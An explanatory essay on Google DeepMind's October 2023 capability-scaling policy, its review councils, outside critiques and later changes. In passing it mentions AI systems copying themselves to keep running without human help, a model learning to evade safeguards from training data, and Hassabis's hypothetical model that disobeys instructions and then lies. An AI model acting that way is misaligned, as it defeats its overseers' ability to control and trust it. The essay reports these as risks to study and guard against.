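# Google DeepMind's October 2023 policy on responsible capability scaling

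## What the UK government asked AI companies for in 2023

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It began in London in 2010 as an independent company, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. The UK government asked the laboratory to describe its safety practices, and it published its answer on 27 October 2023, five days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The company headed the answer, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), "AI Safety Summit: An update on our approach to safety and responsibility". The first section is its policy on responsible capability scaling, the government's name for deciding in advance which risks to watch for as AI models grow more capable, and what to do at each level of risk. The main dispute about the policy is whether it bound the company to anything, or described existing practice and attached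 a plan.

### The request

In March 2023 the UK government still thought it was too early to regulate large general-purpose models directly, and preferred to let existing regulators handle particular uses of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that in May the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss the gravest risks from AI, and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting about them. In June Sunak announced a summit for November, and the government later sent questions to all three companies.

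Formal preparations for the summit began on 4 September. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, lists five objectives for the summit, including "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". That month the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first replied in a letter of 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

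The companies' answers appeared together on 27 October. The UK Government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The web page that collects the answers, a companion to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also includes one from the start-up Inflection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the policies that week in *Thoughts on the AI safety summit company policies*, called Inflection a late addition.

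In a speech the day before, Ritchie and colleagues recount, Sunak complained that only the developers of the most advanced models were testing them, and said the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The request for safety policies suited both positions because it opened the companies' practices to public view and placed no legal duty on them.

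### Why capability, and what the terms mean

A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which officials published alongside the companies' answers, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In its answer, Google DeepMind used "frontier" a little differently, to mean the next generation of models, which it expected to go well beyond those already in use.

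The government called capabilities "the key driver of risk". Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the reasoning to members of Parliament on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected 10 to 100 times that investment in the models of 2024. He said that more investment brings more capability, but that neither governments nor developers can predict what a model will be able to do, least of all in a specific field. So nobody can infer how dangerous a model is from its budget. Someone has to test it, and it helps to decide beforehand how to respond to the results.

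A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as writing code to exploit software flaws or helping a user make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, set in advance, that triggers a stated action. The action is usually a mitigation, meaning any measure that lowers the risk, from tighter security to limits on who may use the model. Much of the security is meant to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

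The government also used capability to select a handful of companies to focus on, because it wanted to leave smaller ones alone and avoid stifling innovation. Ritchie and colleagues note that critics had already attacked this narrow focus, arguing that it would centralise power and direct effort at speculative dangers. OpenAI (2023) resisted the government's vocabulary, declining to call its forthcoming policy a "scaling" policy because better algorithms can raise a model's capability sharply with little increase in scale.

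Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objected more broadly in *Figuring on Biggering* that the risks of scale are social as well as technical. A single car endangers the people near it, while thousands of cars pollute a city and force its redesign, which no test of one car would reveal. He added that the people who build AI may be the worst placed to assess it, since their incentives all favour putting the assessment off. The government's list addresses part of the first point by varying safeguards with how widely a model is released. It addresses the second with outside verification, but makes this optional.

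### What already existed

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google. According to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, the companies made eight non-binding pledges on testing products before release, building secure systems and earning public trust. The UK Government used these commitments as the basis for its own paper, which covered nine areas. It traced six of them to the July commitments and added two more, on misuse and on training data. The remaining area, responsible capability scaling, was listed first and had no counterpart in the July commitments.

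The only precedent was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies* records. Anthropic published it on 19 September 2023, the month of the government's request. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates it to 2023. In the RSP, Anthropic (2023) publicly committed to a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning devastation directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and attaches safety procedures to each. Anthropic's reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, singled out the company's promise to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow the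 safety procedures for their level.

People already disagreed about how much a promise of this kind was worth. In the comments under *Thoughts on the AI safety summit company policies*, one reader argued that Anthropic had named no circumstances in which it would really stop, because it could carry on after completing a list of security measures that it was confident of completing. Another replied that the policy was meant to work this way. A developer has to pause until it meets the standard, but it never has to pause if it meets the standard early, so it has a reason to start the security work at once. Both descriptions seem accurate. The readers disagreed about whether a condition that the company expects to meet counts as a commitment.

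### The seven practices

The government's paper breaks responsible capability scaling into seven practices, the first of which is risk assessment. Developers should assess a model's risks before developing it and again before deploying it, then keep monitoring it. The early assessment matters because a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, since someone may leak or steal the weights. Assessments should cover unlikely but severe harms, draw on outside experts and evidence from earlier models, and consider the model's benefits. Developers may need to reassess a model after training it further or connecting it to new outside tools.

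The government then asked developers to set risk thresholds in advance. They should tie each threshold to concrete test results, so that different people who saw the same evidence would agree on whether a model had met it. The paper's example of an objective is to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. That would not work as a threshold by itself, because two reviewers could disagree over what counts as a significant increase. A company would have to add something like a success rate on a set of hacking tasks.

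The government acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk. It suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings, and that they set buffer thresholds low enough that a fast-improving model would trigger action before it reached the level that worried them. It also suggested that they publish their thresholds and consult outsiders, including governments, when setting them.

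Other industries go further and put numbers on such limits. *Responsible Scaling*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares Anthropic's RSP with the government's guidance and uses those industries' limits as a benchmark. For events that kill 1,000 people or more, it finds that the maximum tolerated probability ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year. It concludes that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that, and recommends that companies define thresholds that others can verify.

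For each threshold, the company should commit in advance to specific mitigations, and take certain development or deployment steps only once they are in place. It should then assess the risk that remains, since the mitigations chosen in advance may prove too weak. The government pointed to a standard from other fields, under which a company accepts a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It also wanted companies to notify the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment, once the mitigations and the new assessment are complete.

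The paper says mitigations should fit the stage a model has reached, and it lists five stages: continued training, small-scale use (such as within the company), large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible release, such as letting anyone download the weights. Some models may be dangerous merely to possess, so their security must be in place before the company's own staff use them. Others become dangerous only at large scale. The paper generally advises companies to try small or reversible deployments first, so that they can notice harm and undo it.

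The government also asked companies to be ready to halt training, or reduce access to a model already in use, if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed mitigations in place. Because customers may have built products on the model, the government suggested warning them that access might be reduced and drawing up contingency plans. This practice depends on the earlier ones because a company needs agreed thresholds to know when to pause.

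The government asked companies to regularly update the authorities and other AI companies on how they assess and reduce risk, including which tests they run on which models, which experts they consult, and which teams take part at each stage. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details, and might publish summaries for everyone else. Anthropic's RSP covered little of this. IAPS found that it mentioned communicating with governments only in one narrow case, the company's response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast.

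The last practice combines internal accountability with outside verification. The board might approve the scaling policy, and named individuals might be accountable for key decisions. Companies should separate roles so that risk management has internal checks. They should also keep records and give outsiders a way, such as independent audits, to confirm that companies follow the policy as written.

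### The standing of the paper

The UK Government's requests were voluntary. It described its paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations, and wrote that the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". It said that companies would be best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and that some might prove infeasible or undesirable.

Soares thought most of the government's requests were reasonable, but found independent risk assessment glaringly absent. This criticism is a little harsh, since the government's paper recommends outside evaluators at length, though it doesn't require companies to use them. His deeper complaint was that under responsible capability scaling, developers keep scaling by default, and the most careful of them name vague conditions for stopping. He wanted no scaling unless a developer could show that it really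 needed to scale.

The paper and the companies' answers came out on the same day, so the companies were not responding to the published text. They had the questions in the government's September letter, and some may have known more, since the government says it worked with companies throughout the drafting. The headings in the answers suggest some of what the letter contained. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both wrote about "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", where the government's paper has "preventing and monitoring model misuse". They probably took the phrase from the letter, since two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently. Where an answer differs from the seven practices, the reason may therefore be only that the company had not seen that item in such detail.

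Google DeepMind wrote that the technology secretary had asked about seven areas of safety, while the government and Anthropic both give nine. Neither Google DeepMind's answer nor the government's paper explains the difference. The company's answer still covers all nine topics in eight sections, one of which combines vulnerability reports and misuse monitoring. It then adds a ninth section on the social benefits of AI.

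## What Google DeepMind's policy said

Half of the October 2023 policy describes a review process that Google DeepMind already ran on its models. The other half outlines a process for more powerful models, mostly in terms of what the company was "exploring" and "considering". Google DeepMind told the government that some of the government's questions concerned practices already in use across the company, while others concerned practices it was still building or exploring. It set no date for finishing the latter and expected only to make progress "in the months and years ahead".

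### How the company reviewed its models

Google DeepMind's review process started from the AI Principles, which its parent company, Google, introduced in 2018 and applied to all Google AI products. The principles set seven objectives: social benefit, avoidance of unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy, scientific excellence, and availability only for uses that fit the principles. Google also said it would not build weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms, or technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also excluded technology likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

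These exclusions suit single-purpose products better than frontier models. A chatbot that could help someone design a pathogen is not mainly a weapon, because nearly everyone uses it for something else. Only the exclusion for overall harm would clearly cover it, and the company applies that exclusion by weighing benefits against risks case by case. Reviewers therefore need to know what the model can do and how people might misuse it.

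Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team gathered much of that information. When researchers proposed to build or update a model, this team worked with them to determine whether it might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, they prepared an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document that sets out a model's risks and benefits, how each might come about, and which mitigations the developers plan. The teams updated the document during development. For many assessments, they also drew on dedicated research or consulted outside experts, as they did around the release of the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predicted protein structures.

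Google DeepMind also evaluated its leading models. For the language models then in public use, including the one behind its chatbot Bard, the evaluations covered content safety, fairness and inclusion. In October 2023 the company was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities in four fields: biosecurity, such as whether a model could give real help with a biological attack; persuasion and manipulation; cybersecurity; and autonomous replication and adaptation, which means a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and keep running without human help.

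Developers at Google DeepMind used evaluations to improve their models, while separate internal teams ran "held-out" evaluations, which the developers did not train against, and reported the results to the company's governance bodies. Held-out evaluations matter because a team that trains a model against a known test can raise its score without making the model safer. Internal red teams, which probe a system as an attacker would, also examined the leading models, and the company brought in some testers from outside Google.

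All this material went to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), a rotating group of senior leaders from different teams and functions. It had held regular review meetings for more than five years. The council "makes recommendations" on whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and under what conditions. The policy does not give it the power to stop a project. Google DeepMind did not explain who received the recommendations, or what happened if a project team disagreed with them.

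An advisory council of senior leaders can have a lot of influence, since few project teams would want to ignore the people who run the company. But Google DeepMind did not say in the policy whether the RSC had ever advised against releasing a model, or whether anyone had overruled it. The only result the company cited was SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated content, which it gave as an example of a new mitigation the council had helped bring about.

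Google also had a Responsible AI Council at the parent-company level. It included senior executives and considered novel and high-risk issues in model development and deployment, while the RSC regularly reviewed the laboratory's own work. A central Google team carried out ethical reviews of new AI technology before launch. The policy does not specify how a case passed from one council to the other, or which one prevailed if they disagreed.

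### The plan for more capable models

Google DeepMind said future models would need further measures because they might develop unplanned abilities, might be dangerous even before release, and could cause harm on a larger scale. The company was therefore exploring wider tests for dangerous capabilities, stronger mitigations, and better public disclosure, along with a framework to connect them. The framework might include guidelines that match evaluation results to recommended mitigations.

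Four considerations guided the team designing the framework. "Proportionality" meant matching a model's mitigations to its potential risks, so that a weak model would not face the same restrictions as a dangerous one. "Informed judgement" meant basing mitigations on evaluations, red-teaming and expert opinion together, and being cautious where evidence was scarce. Staff would also work with specialists in each "risk domain" (an area, such as biosecurity, where a model might cause significant harm) to design tests that reveal as much as possible about that harm. Finally, they would treat information security as critical for any model open to serious misuse.

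To put proportionality into practice, the company proposed a range of risk categories, each with its own recommended mitigations. Models in the lowest category would need only the existing review process. For models in higher categories, the company might impose strict information security, require an internal review before anyone extended the model, inform "appropriate stakeholders", and track all deployments and modified versions so that it could withdraw them.

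Staff would assign each model a category before training it. To do this, they would project its performance, compare it with similar models that had already been through the process, and allow a margin for error. During training, they would monitor whether the model performed significantly better than forecast, and some categories might already require mitigations. After training, they would apply the mitigations for the original category. A team that wanted to relax them could submit the model to an expert committee, which would review the evaluations, red-teaming and specialist advice, and could change the category.

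The following example shows how the steps fit together. The model, called Heron, is invented, as are the scores, the margin and the four risk categories, which run from A (lowest) to D. Suppose the company tests models on a set of hacking tasks and puts a model in category C if it might solve more than 55% of them. Two earlier models solved 20% and 35%, and the second used ten times as much computing power as the first. Heron will use ten times as much as the second, so the company forecasts another 15-point rise, to 50%. It adds a margin of 10 points and treats Heron as a model that might solve 60%. Heron therefore starts in category C, although the forecast alone would have put it in B.

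In this example, category C requires strict security for the model weights from the first day of training, and an internal review before anyone connects the model to new tools. Halfway through training, Heron scores 42% against the company's forecast of 40%, so training continues. The finished model scores 52%, slightly above the forecast but well inside the margin. The product team now wants lighter controls and has to ask the expert committee. The committee may move Heron down to B if the evidence shows that it can complete single steps of a cyberattack but never a whole one. If the evidence is limited, Heron should stay in C.

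The outcome depends on those numbers, and the policy has no equivalent for any of them. With a margin of 4 points instead of 10, Heron would have started in category B and gone through all of its training with weaker security. Google DeepMind did not state how large the margin would be, how many categories it would use, or who would sit on the committee. The committee might have consisted of independent specialists or of the same leaders who sat on the RSC.

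The largest gap in the policy is that it describes monitoring to make sure a model is not "significantly exceeding" its predicted performance, but specifies no action if the model is. If Heron had scored 70% halfway through training, the staff in the sketch would have had no rule for deciding whether to pause, move the model up a category or carry on. The government had asked for an action of this kind, a readiness to halt training.

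Google DeepMind's plan handles unknown risks well because it applies safeguards before testing, based on a forecast, and a team needs evidence to remove them. A missing test would leave the safeguards in place, though a misleading one could still lead the committee to relax them too soon. If a company instead adds safeguards only when a test reveals a danger, a poor test leaves a dangerous model unprotected. Because Google DeepMind's process starts before training, it would also cover models that the company never releases.

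This strength depends on forecasting, which was a known weakness. In its answer on vulnerabilities, Google DeepMind warned that developers sometimes discover a model's new abilities only once it is widely available. A forecast could be accurate about general performance and still miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. The plan deals with such surprises through the margin for error and the monitoring, but Google DeepMind gave no numbers for either.

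### Why the company went no further

Google DeepMind thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need these methods. It wanted to start preparing anyway, because the infrastructure would take time to build. Its judgement about the 2023 models was plausible, but the company was still developing its dangerous capability evaluations, so it could not base that judgement on a full set of them.

Its second reason, the immaturity of evaluation science, is harder to dismiss. The field had no standard tests or agreed procedures. Some tests, such as an experiment in a biology laboratory to check whether a model's advice works, were difficult to run for practical or legal reasons. Developers might also start aiming for good scores, which would then no longer measure safety. The company concluded that nobody should rely on evaluations as a failsafe.

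Deciding how safe is safe enough also involves a value judgement, which Google DeepMind thought should be made "in a legitimate way". Scientific evidence alone is not enough to decide how much extra risk of a cyberattack the public should accept in return for a useful model, and a laboratory that set the figure alone would be making that choice for everyone. This is a good argument for consulting others before setting a threshold, but a weaker one for having no threshold in the meantime, because a company that trains and releases models without one is also choosing, less openly, how much risk to accept.

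The company also argued that policies must stay flexible while people understand the risks so poorly, and that all frontier developers should eventually follow a shared process for managing them. It pointed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had recently founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as one place to develop that process. A shared process would reduce the pressure on careful companies to keep up with careless ones. But a company can publish numerical thresholds and still stay flexible by revising them as it learns more.

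These reasons make a reasonable case for calling the second half a plan. Precise thresholds might have given the government false confidence if the company had no reliable way to measure them. The reasons explain less well why the company left out details that needed no scientific progress, such as who would sit on the committee and who would have the authority to stop a training run.

### What became of the review process

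Google DeepMind's 2023 policy quoted the exclusions in Google's AI Principles and described the principles as containing commitments that "we pledge to uphold". Fifteen months later, on 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a shorter set and dropped the list of areas it would not enter, including weapons and surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, announced the change. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

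The new principles have three themes, which Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. They centre on pursuing AI projects whose likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This is close to the old test for technology likely to cause overall harm, and it now replaces all four exclusions. The new principles still mention international law and human rights, but as standards that Google's oversight should respect, whereas the old ones ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened them.

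This was a substantial change for the RSC, whose job is to help uphold the principles. Under the 2023 list, a proposal to build a weapon would have failed at the start. Since February 2025, reviewers have had to weigh such a proposal's benefits against its risks. Google changed the principles without changing the review process, so even an accurate description of that process could not guarantee its results.

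In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) still described the RSC as reviewing ethics and safety assessments, much as it had in 2023. Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* names the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The RSC works closely with a newer AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. That council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

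A different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, now "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). This partly fills a gap in the 2023 policy, which left unclear who made the final decision. Google did not say who sits on the forum or whether it has to follow the RSC's advice, and the report's passage on governance forums does not mention the RSC. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, which advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Its members are senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

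The teams around the council have moved several times. The central ethical review team was probably Responsible Innovation, which checked Google's projects against the AI Principles. It lost its leader in January 2024 and Google began to restructure it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that 90% of the team's staff moved to Trust and Safety. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the work would continue in a stronger form. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving other responsibility teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

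In 2026 Google decided to move people in the opposite direction, transferring an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. The team's work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, members feared losing their independence and their access to the work of the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Some asked to join research teams that were staying, and the company refused.

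Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models. The staff were concerned about access, which Google itself had cited in 2024 as a reason for moving such teams closer to the developers. An Ethics and Safety Assessment depends on that access because its writers have to follow a model through development and revise their findings as it changes. It is unclear whether King moved with the team, or whether the change affected the RSC.

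## How outside reviewers judged the policy

Outside reviewers largely agreed that Google DeepMind's policy was worse than Anthropic's and better than Amazon's or Meta's. They disagreed about whether it was good, mostly because they judged it by different standards.

### Coverage of the government's list

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, produced the most systematic assessment, which Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published within four days of the companies' answers. They checked each answer against all 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave 2 points if the company met a practice, 1 if it "maybe" did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84.

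Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 63 points, about one more than OpenAI's 62.

Google DeepMind did fairly well in most areas. The reviewers singled out its rule that any team wanting data for research, including for training frontier models, must first apply to a dedicated data team. Google DeepMind lost points mainly on responsible capability scaling, because it was still preparing its approach to future models and had not published a policy. The reviewers therefore treated its section on scaling as an announcement of a future policy. OpenAI lost points there for the same reason, and Microsoft lost points because it simply referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy.

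Such a score measures how much of a list a company covered, not whether the company did what it wrote. The companies answered roughly the same questions, and the reviewers published their spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores. But because the reviewers scored written answers, a company could lose points through poor drafting. Amazon's answer was short, and Anthropic seems to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data.

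Google DeepMind's 75% is weak evidence about its policy on scaling, partly because of how the score is weighted. If the government's seven practices on responsible capability scaling count as seven of the 42, they are worth 14 of the 84 points. A company with no scaling policy could then have scored 83%, more than Anthropic got, by meeting every other practice.

### Substance or platitudes

Nate Soares of MIRI applied a much harsher standard. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he wrote that every policy implied huge and unnecessary risks to civilisation, and that he would have given all the companies an F. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI at least paid lip service to the right priorities, but Google DeepMind did not, and he described its answer as "low-content corporate platitudes".

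The label is partly fair. Much of the answer recounts Google's long experience with security and its scientific achievements, and some of the considerations behind the plan, such as proportionate mitigations and informed judgement, are hard to disagree with. The label fits the plan itself less well, because keeping safeguards in place until a team produces evidence for relaxing them is a real design choice that a product team might well object to.

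Soares, who had only skimmed the answers, put Microsoft ahead of Google DeepMind in a draft because he thought Google DeepMind was reducing the problem to short-term concerns about bias. Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same MIRI post, ranked Google DeepMind far above Microsoft. He replied that Google DeepMind's answers were as good or better in all nine areas. Google DeepMind had listed help with assembling a bioweapon among the flaws that outsiders might report, while Microsoft never mentioned biological weapons or catastrophes. Soares then moved Google DeepMind slightly above Microsoft, although the published post still describes Microsoft as closer to his lower bar.

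The text supports Gray's view. Google DeepMind wrote in the introduction that future systems might plausibly carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people or develop weapons, and that alignment failures could lead them to cause unintended harm.

Gray complained that the company kept changing the subject from risks to benefits. In its section on monitoring for misuse, the company described tracking how researchers used AlphaFold and reported more than a million users and potential savings of trillions of dollars, but did not mention checking whether anyone was designing harmful proteins. The criticism of this example is fair, though the same section also describes teams that search social media and news reports for threats to Google's systems.

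Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much by comparing such documents. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and it was hard to say whether the difference mattered. He thought a useful evaluation would have to look at the companies' track records and other statements.

### How much the policy bound the company

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the answers after the summit. He liked Google DeepMind's emphasis on checks before and during training and thought its document was better than none, but found "nothing binding" in it. He credited the company with a commitment to act at once if a model performed unexpectedly well, though it had described only monitoring. He also thought the company was concerned entirely with misuse, although it was developing tests for autonomous replication, a danger that doesn't require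 a malicious user.

A comparison with the government's seven practices bears out his main criticism.

| Practice | Result | What Google DeepMind's answer contained |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Met | Assessments from the proposal stage onwards, though tests for the most severe harms were unfinished |
| Risk thresholds | Absent | Risk categories under consideration, with no boundaries between them |
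| Mitigations committed to in advance | Absent | "Recommended mitigations" for each category, as an option the company was exploring |
| Mitigations suited to each stage | Partly met | A gradual release of the chatbot Bard, and a sketch of measures for future models during and after training |
| Preparation to pause | Absent | Monitoring during training, with no stated response |
| Sharing with governments and companies | Partly met | Work with a UK government taskforce and other developers, but no promise to report a model's risks |
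| Accountability and outside verification | Partly met | Internal councils and some outside testers, but no audit of whether the company followed its policy |

The three missing elements are closely connected. Mitigations and a pause both depend on thresholds, and Google DeepMind discussed thresholds only to explain why they were hard to set. IAPS was not satisfied even with Anthropic's thresholds.

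A team can decline a mitigation that is "recommended", and the company said that models in some categories "may" have mitigations during training. This wording suits a research plan, which is how the company presented this part of its answer, but it would have given staff little to cite against a product team that wanted to move quickly.

The Responsibility and Safety Council could still have advised against continuing with a particular model. But the UK Government had also asked for contingency plans. Google sold outside developers access to its models through its cloud business, so a sudden withdrawal would have disrupted other companies' products. An AI company that hasn't planned for such disruption has one more reason not to pause.

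Google DeepMind allowed more outside testing than the table shows. It gave selected researchers access to one of its leading models and took part in a public event at the DEF CON security conference where hackers attacked AI systems from several developers. These efforts tested models, not whether the company follows its own policy. Google DeepMind supported the growth of an independent assurance industry but did not offer to have its own decisions independently reviewed.

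Jack Stilgoe criticized the government's whole idea of responsible capability scaling. He did not review Google DeepMind's policy, but his criticism applies to it. Stilgoe doubted that companies could give an honest account of their own risks, and pointed to studies of hazards that people had overlooked for decades. The first warnings about asbestos, for example, came at the end of the 19th century, and a ban took another hundred years. He also reported that Rachel Coldicutt, of the consultancy Careful Industries, shared his doubts about self-assessment but thought the proposals were a good start because they encouraged companies to consider risks early.

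Google DeepMind's separate testing teams partly answer Stilgoe's concern, but they reported to the company's own leaders. He wanted the government's planned AI Safety Institute to assess the risks, with a much wider range of people involved. Soares proposed panels of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was. Both men favoured independent assessment, though they agree on little else, and the case for it does not depend on which risks turn out to be serious. Soares fears human extinction, while Stilgoe thinks talk of "imaginary risks from magical technologies" distracts from surveillance and labour rights.

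### Fixed rules and judgement

These reviews reflect a disagreement about whether a developer should set its rules in advance at all. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the case for doing so. If a developer states in advance when it would stop, outsiders can compare its conduct with that rule. Staff who want to delay a launch can also point to a rule the company agreed to before the launch was at stake.

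Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's makes safeguards more urgent and a pause more likely. He did not think such a policy could replace regulation, and METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Rohin Shah argued for relying on judgement rather than firm safety commitments. Shah leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, but he was giving his own opinions, not the company's. His main objection to firm commitments was that the research keeps changing. A few years earlier, many researchers had wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so that the models could help with that work. Many now prefer to remove such writing from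 the training data, partly because a model might learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would have to continue a practice its own researchers had come to think harmful.

Shah also thought that written promises don't work, because a company that wants to escape a rule will find a way around it unless the rule is so strict that no company would accept it. He preferred outside auditors with enough time and access to understand the details. Failing that, he supported careful public scorecards. His favourite was AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also worked on the Leverhulme Centre's review.

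This argument is stronger against rules about technical methods, which go out of date quickly, than against promises about procedure, such as letting qualified auditors in. Shah's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the example of auditors, and Shah agreed that such commitments were better. He still worried that they could backfire if, for instance, an auditor with weaker security leaked the results of tests on biological weapons. But a company could write an exception for sensitive material and keep the rest of the promise.

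Relying on judgement also makes it matter whose judgement prevails. Shah described his team's role as advisory. If it opposed a launch and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed, Pichai's decision would stand, so even someone who trusted Shah completely could want a rule that constrained Pichai.

Anthropic's experience offers evidence for both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, as part of the stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025. But it had found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the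 trials finished. These difficulties make Google DeepMind's caution about evaluations in 2023 look well founded.

Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explained the company's reasoning that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. The old rules had also given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honor, but noted that its new reports still relied largely on its own account of itself.

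Others were more critical. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers saw the change as a broken commitment.

Anthropic's rules therefore improved its safeguards while they were practical to follow, but the company dropped a promise when it expected compliance to become too burdensome. Critics could point to the retreat by quoting that promise. Google DeepMind's plan for future models contained no promise that outsiders could have shown it had broken. Shah finds Google's statements easier to trust than its rivals' because the company is cautious about what it promises. Yet the firmest pledge in the October 2023 policy was to uphold the AI Principles, and Google later removed the list of exclusions from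 those principles.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of policies from across the industry, found that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from weakened commitments unless companies record and explain their changes. A company that prefers judgement to rules could still allow outside scrutiny by publishing those records and letting auditors examine its decisions. Google DeepMind argued for flexibility in October 2023 but offered neither, although Shah's case for judgement depends on such scrutiny.

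## How the plan became the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on 17 May 2024, just under seven months after the October 2023 policy. The FSF added named danger levels and a testing schedule, but it dropped the earlier plan's most cautious feature, applying safeguards before any test showed a need for them.

### From October 2023 to May 2024

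In an early 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether the company would publish a framework like those of the other two leading laboratories, with safeguards that it must have in place before it continued developing or releasing a model. Hassabis said yes, according to the transcript, titled *Demis Hassabis*. He said the company already had such rules "implicitly internally", in safety councils led by people such as Shane Legg, and would publish material on them over the coming months.

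This is slightly at odds with the October 2023 policy, in which the company was still exploring how to match safeguards to risks. Hassabis may have meant that senior staff broadly agreed on when they would stop but had not written down any thresholds. When Patel asked what would make him halt the training of Gemini 2, he described a model that did something its developers had told it not to do and then lied about it. He said he would "ideally pause" and find out why. He also said that developers can often predict a model's training loss, a statistical measure of its errors, but not always the abilities that follow from it. This supports the doubts about the forecasts in the 2023 plan.

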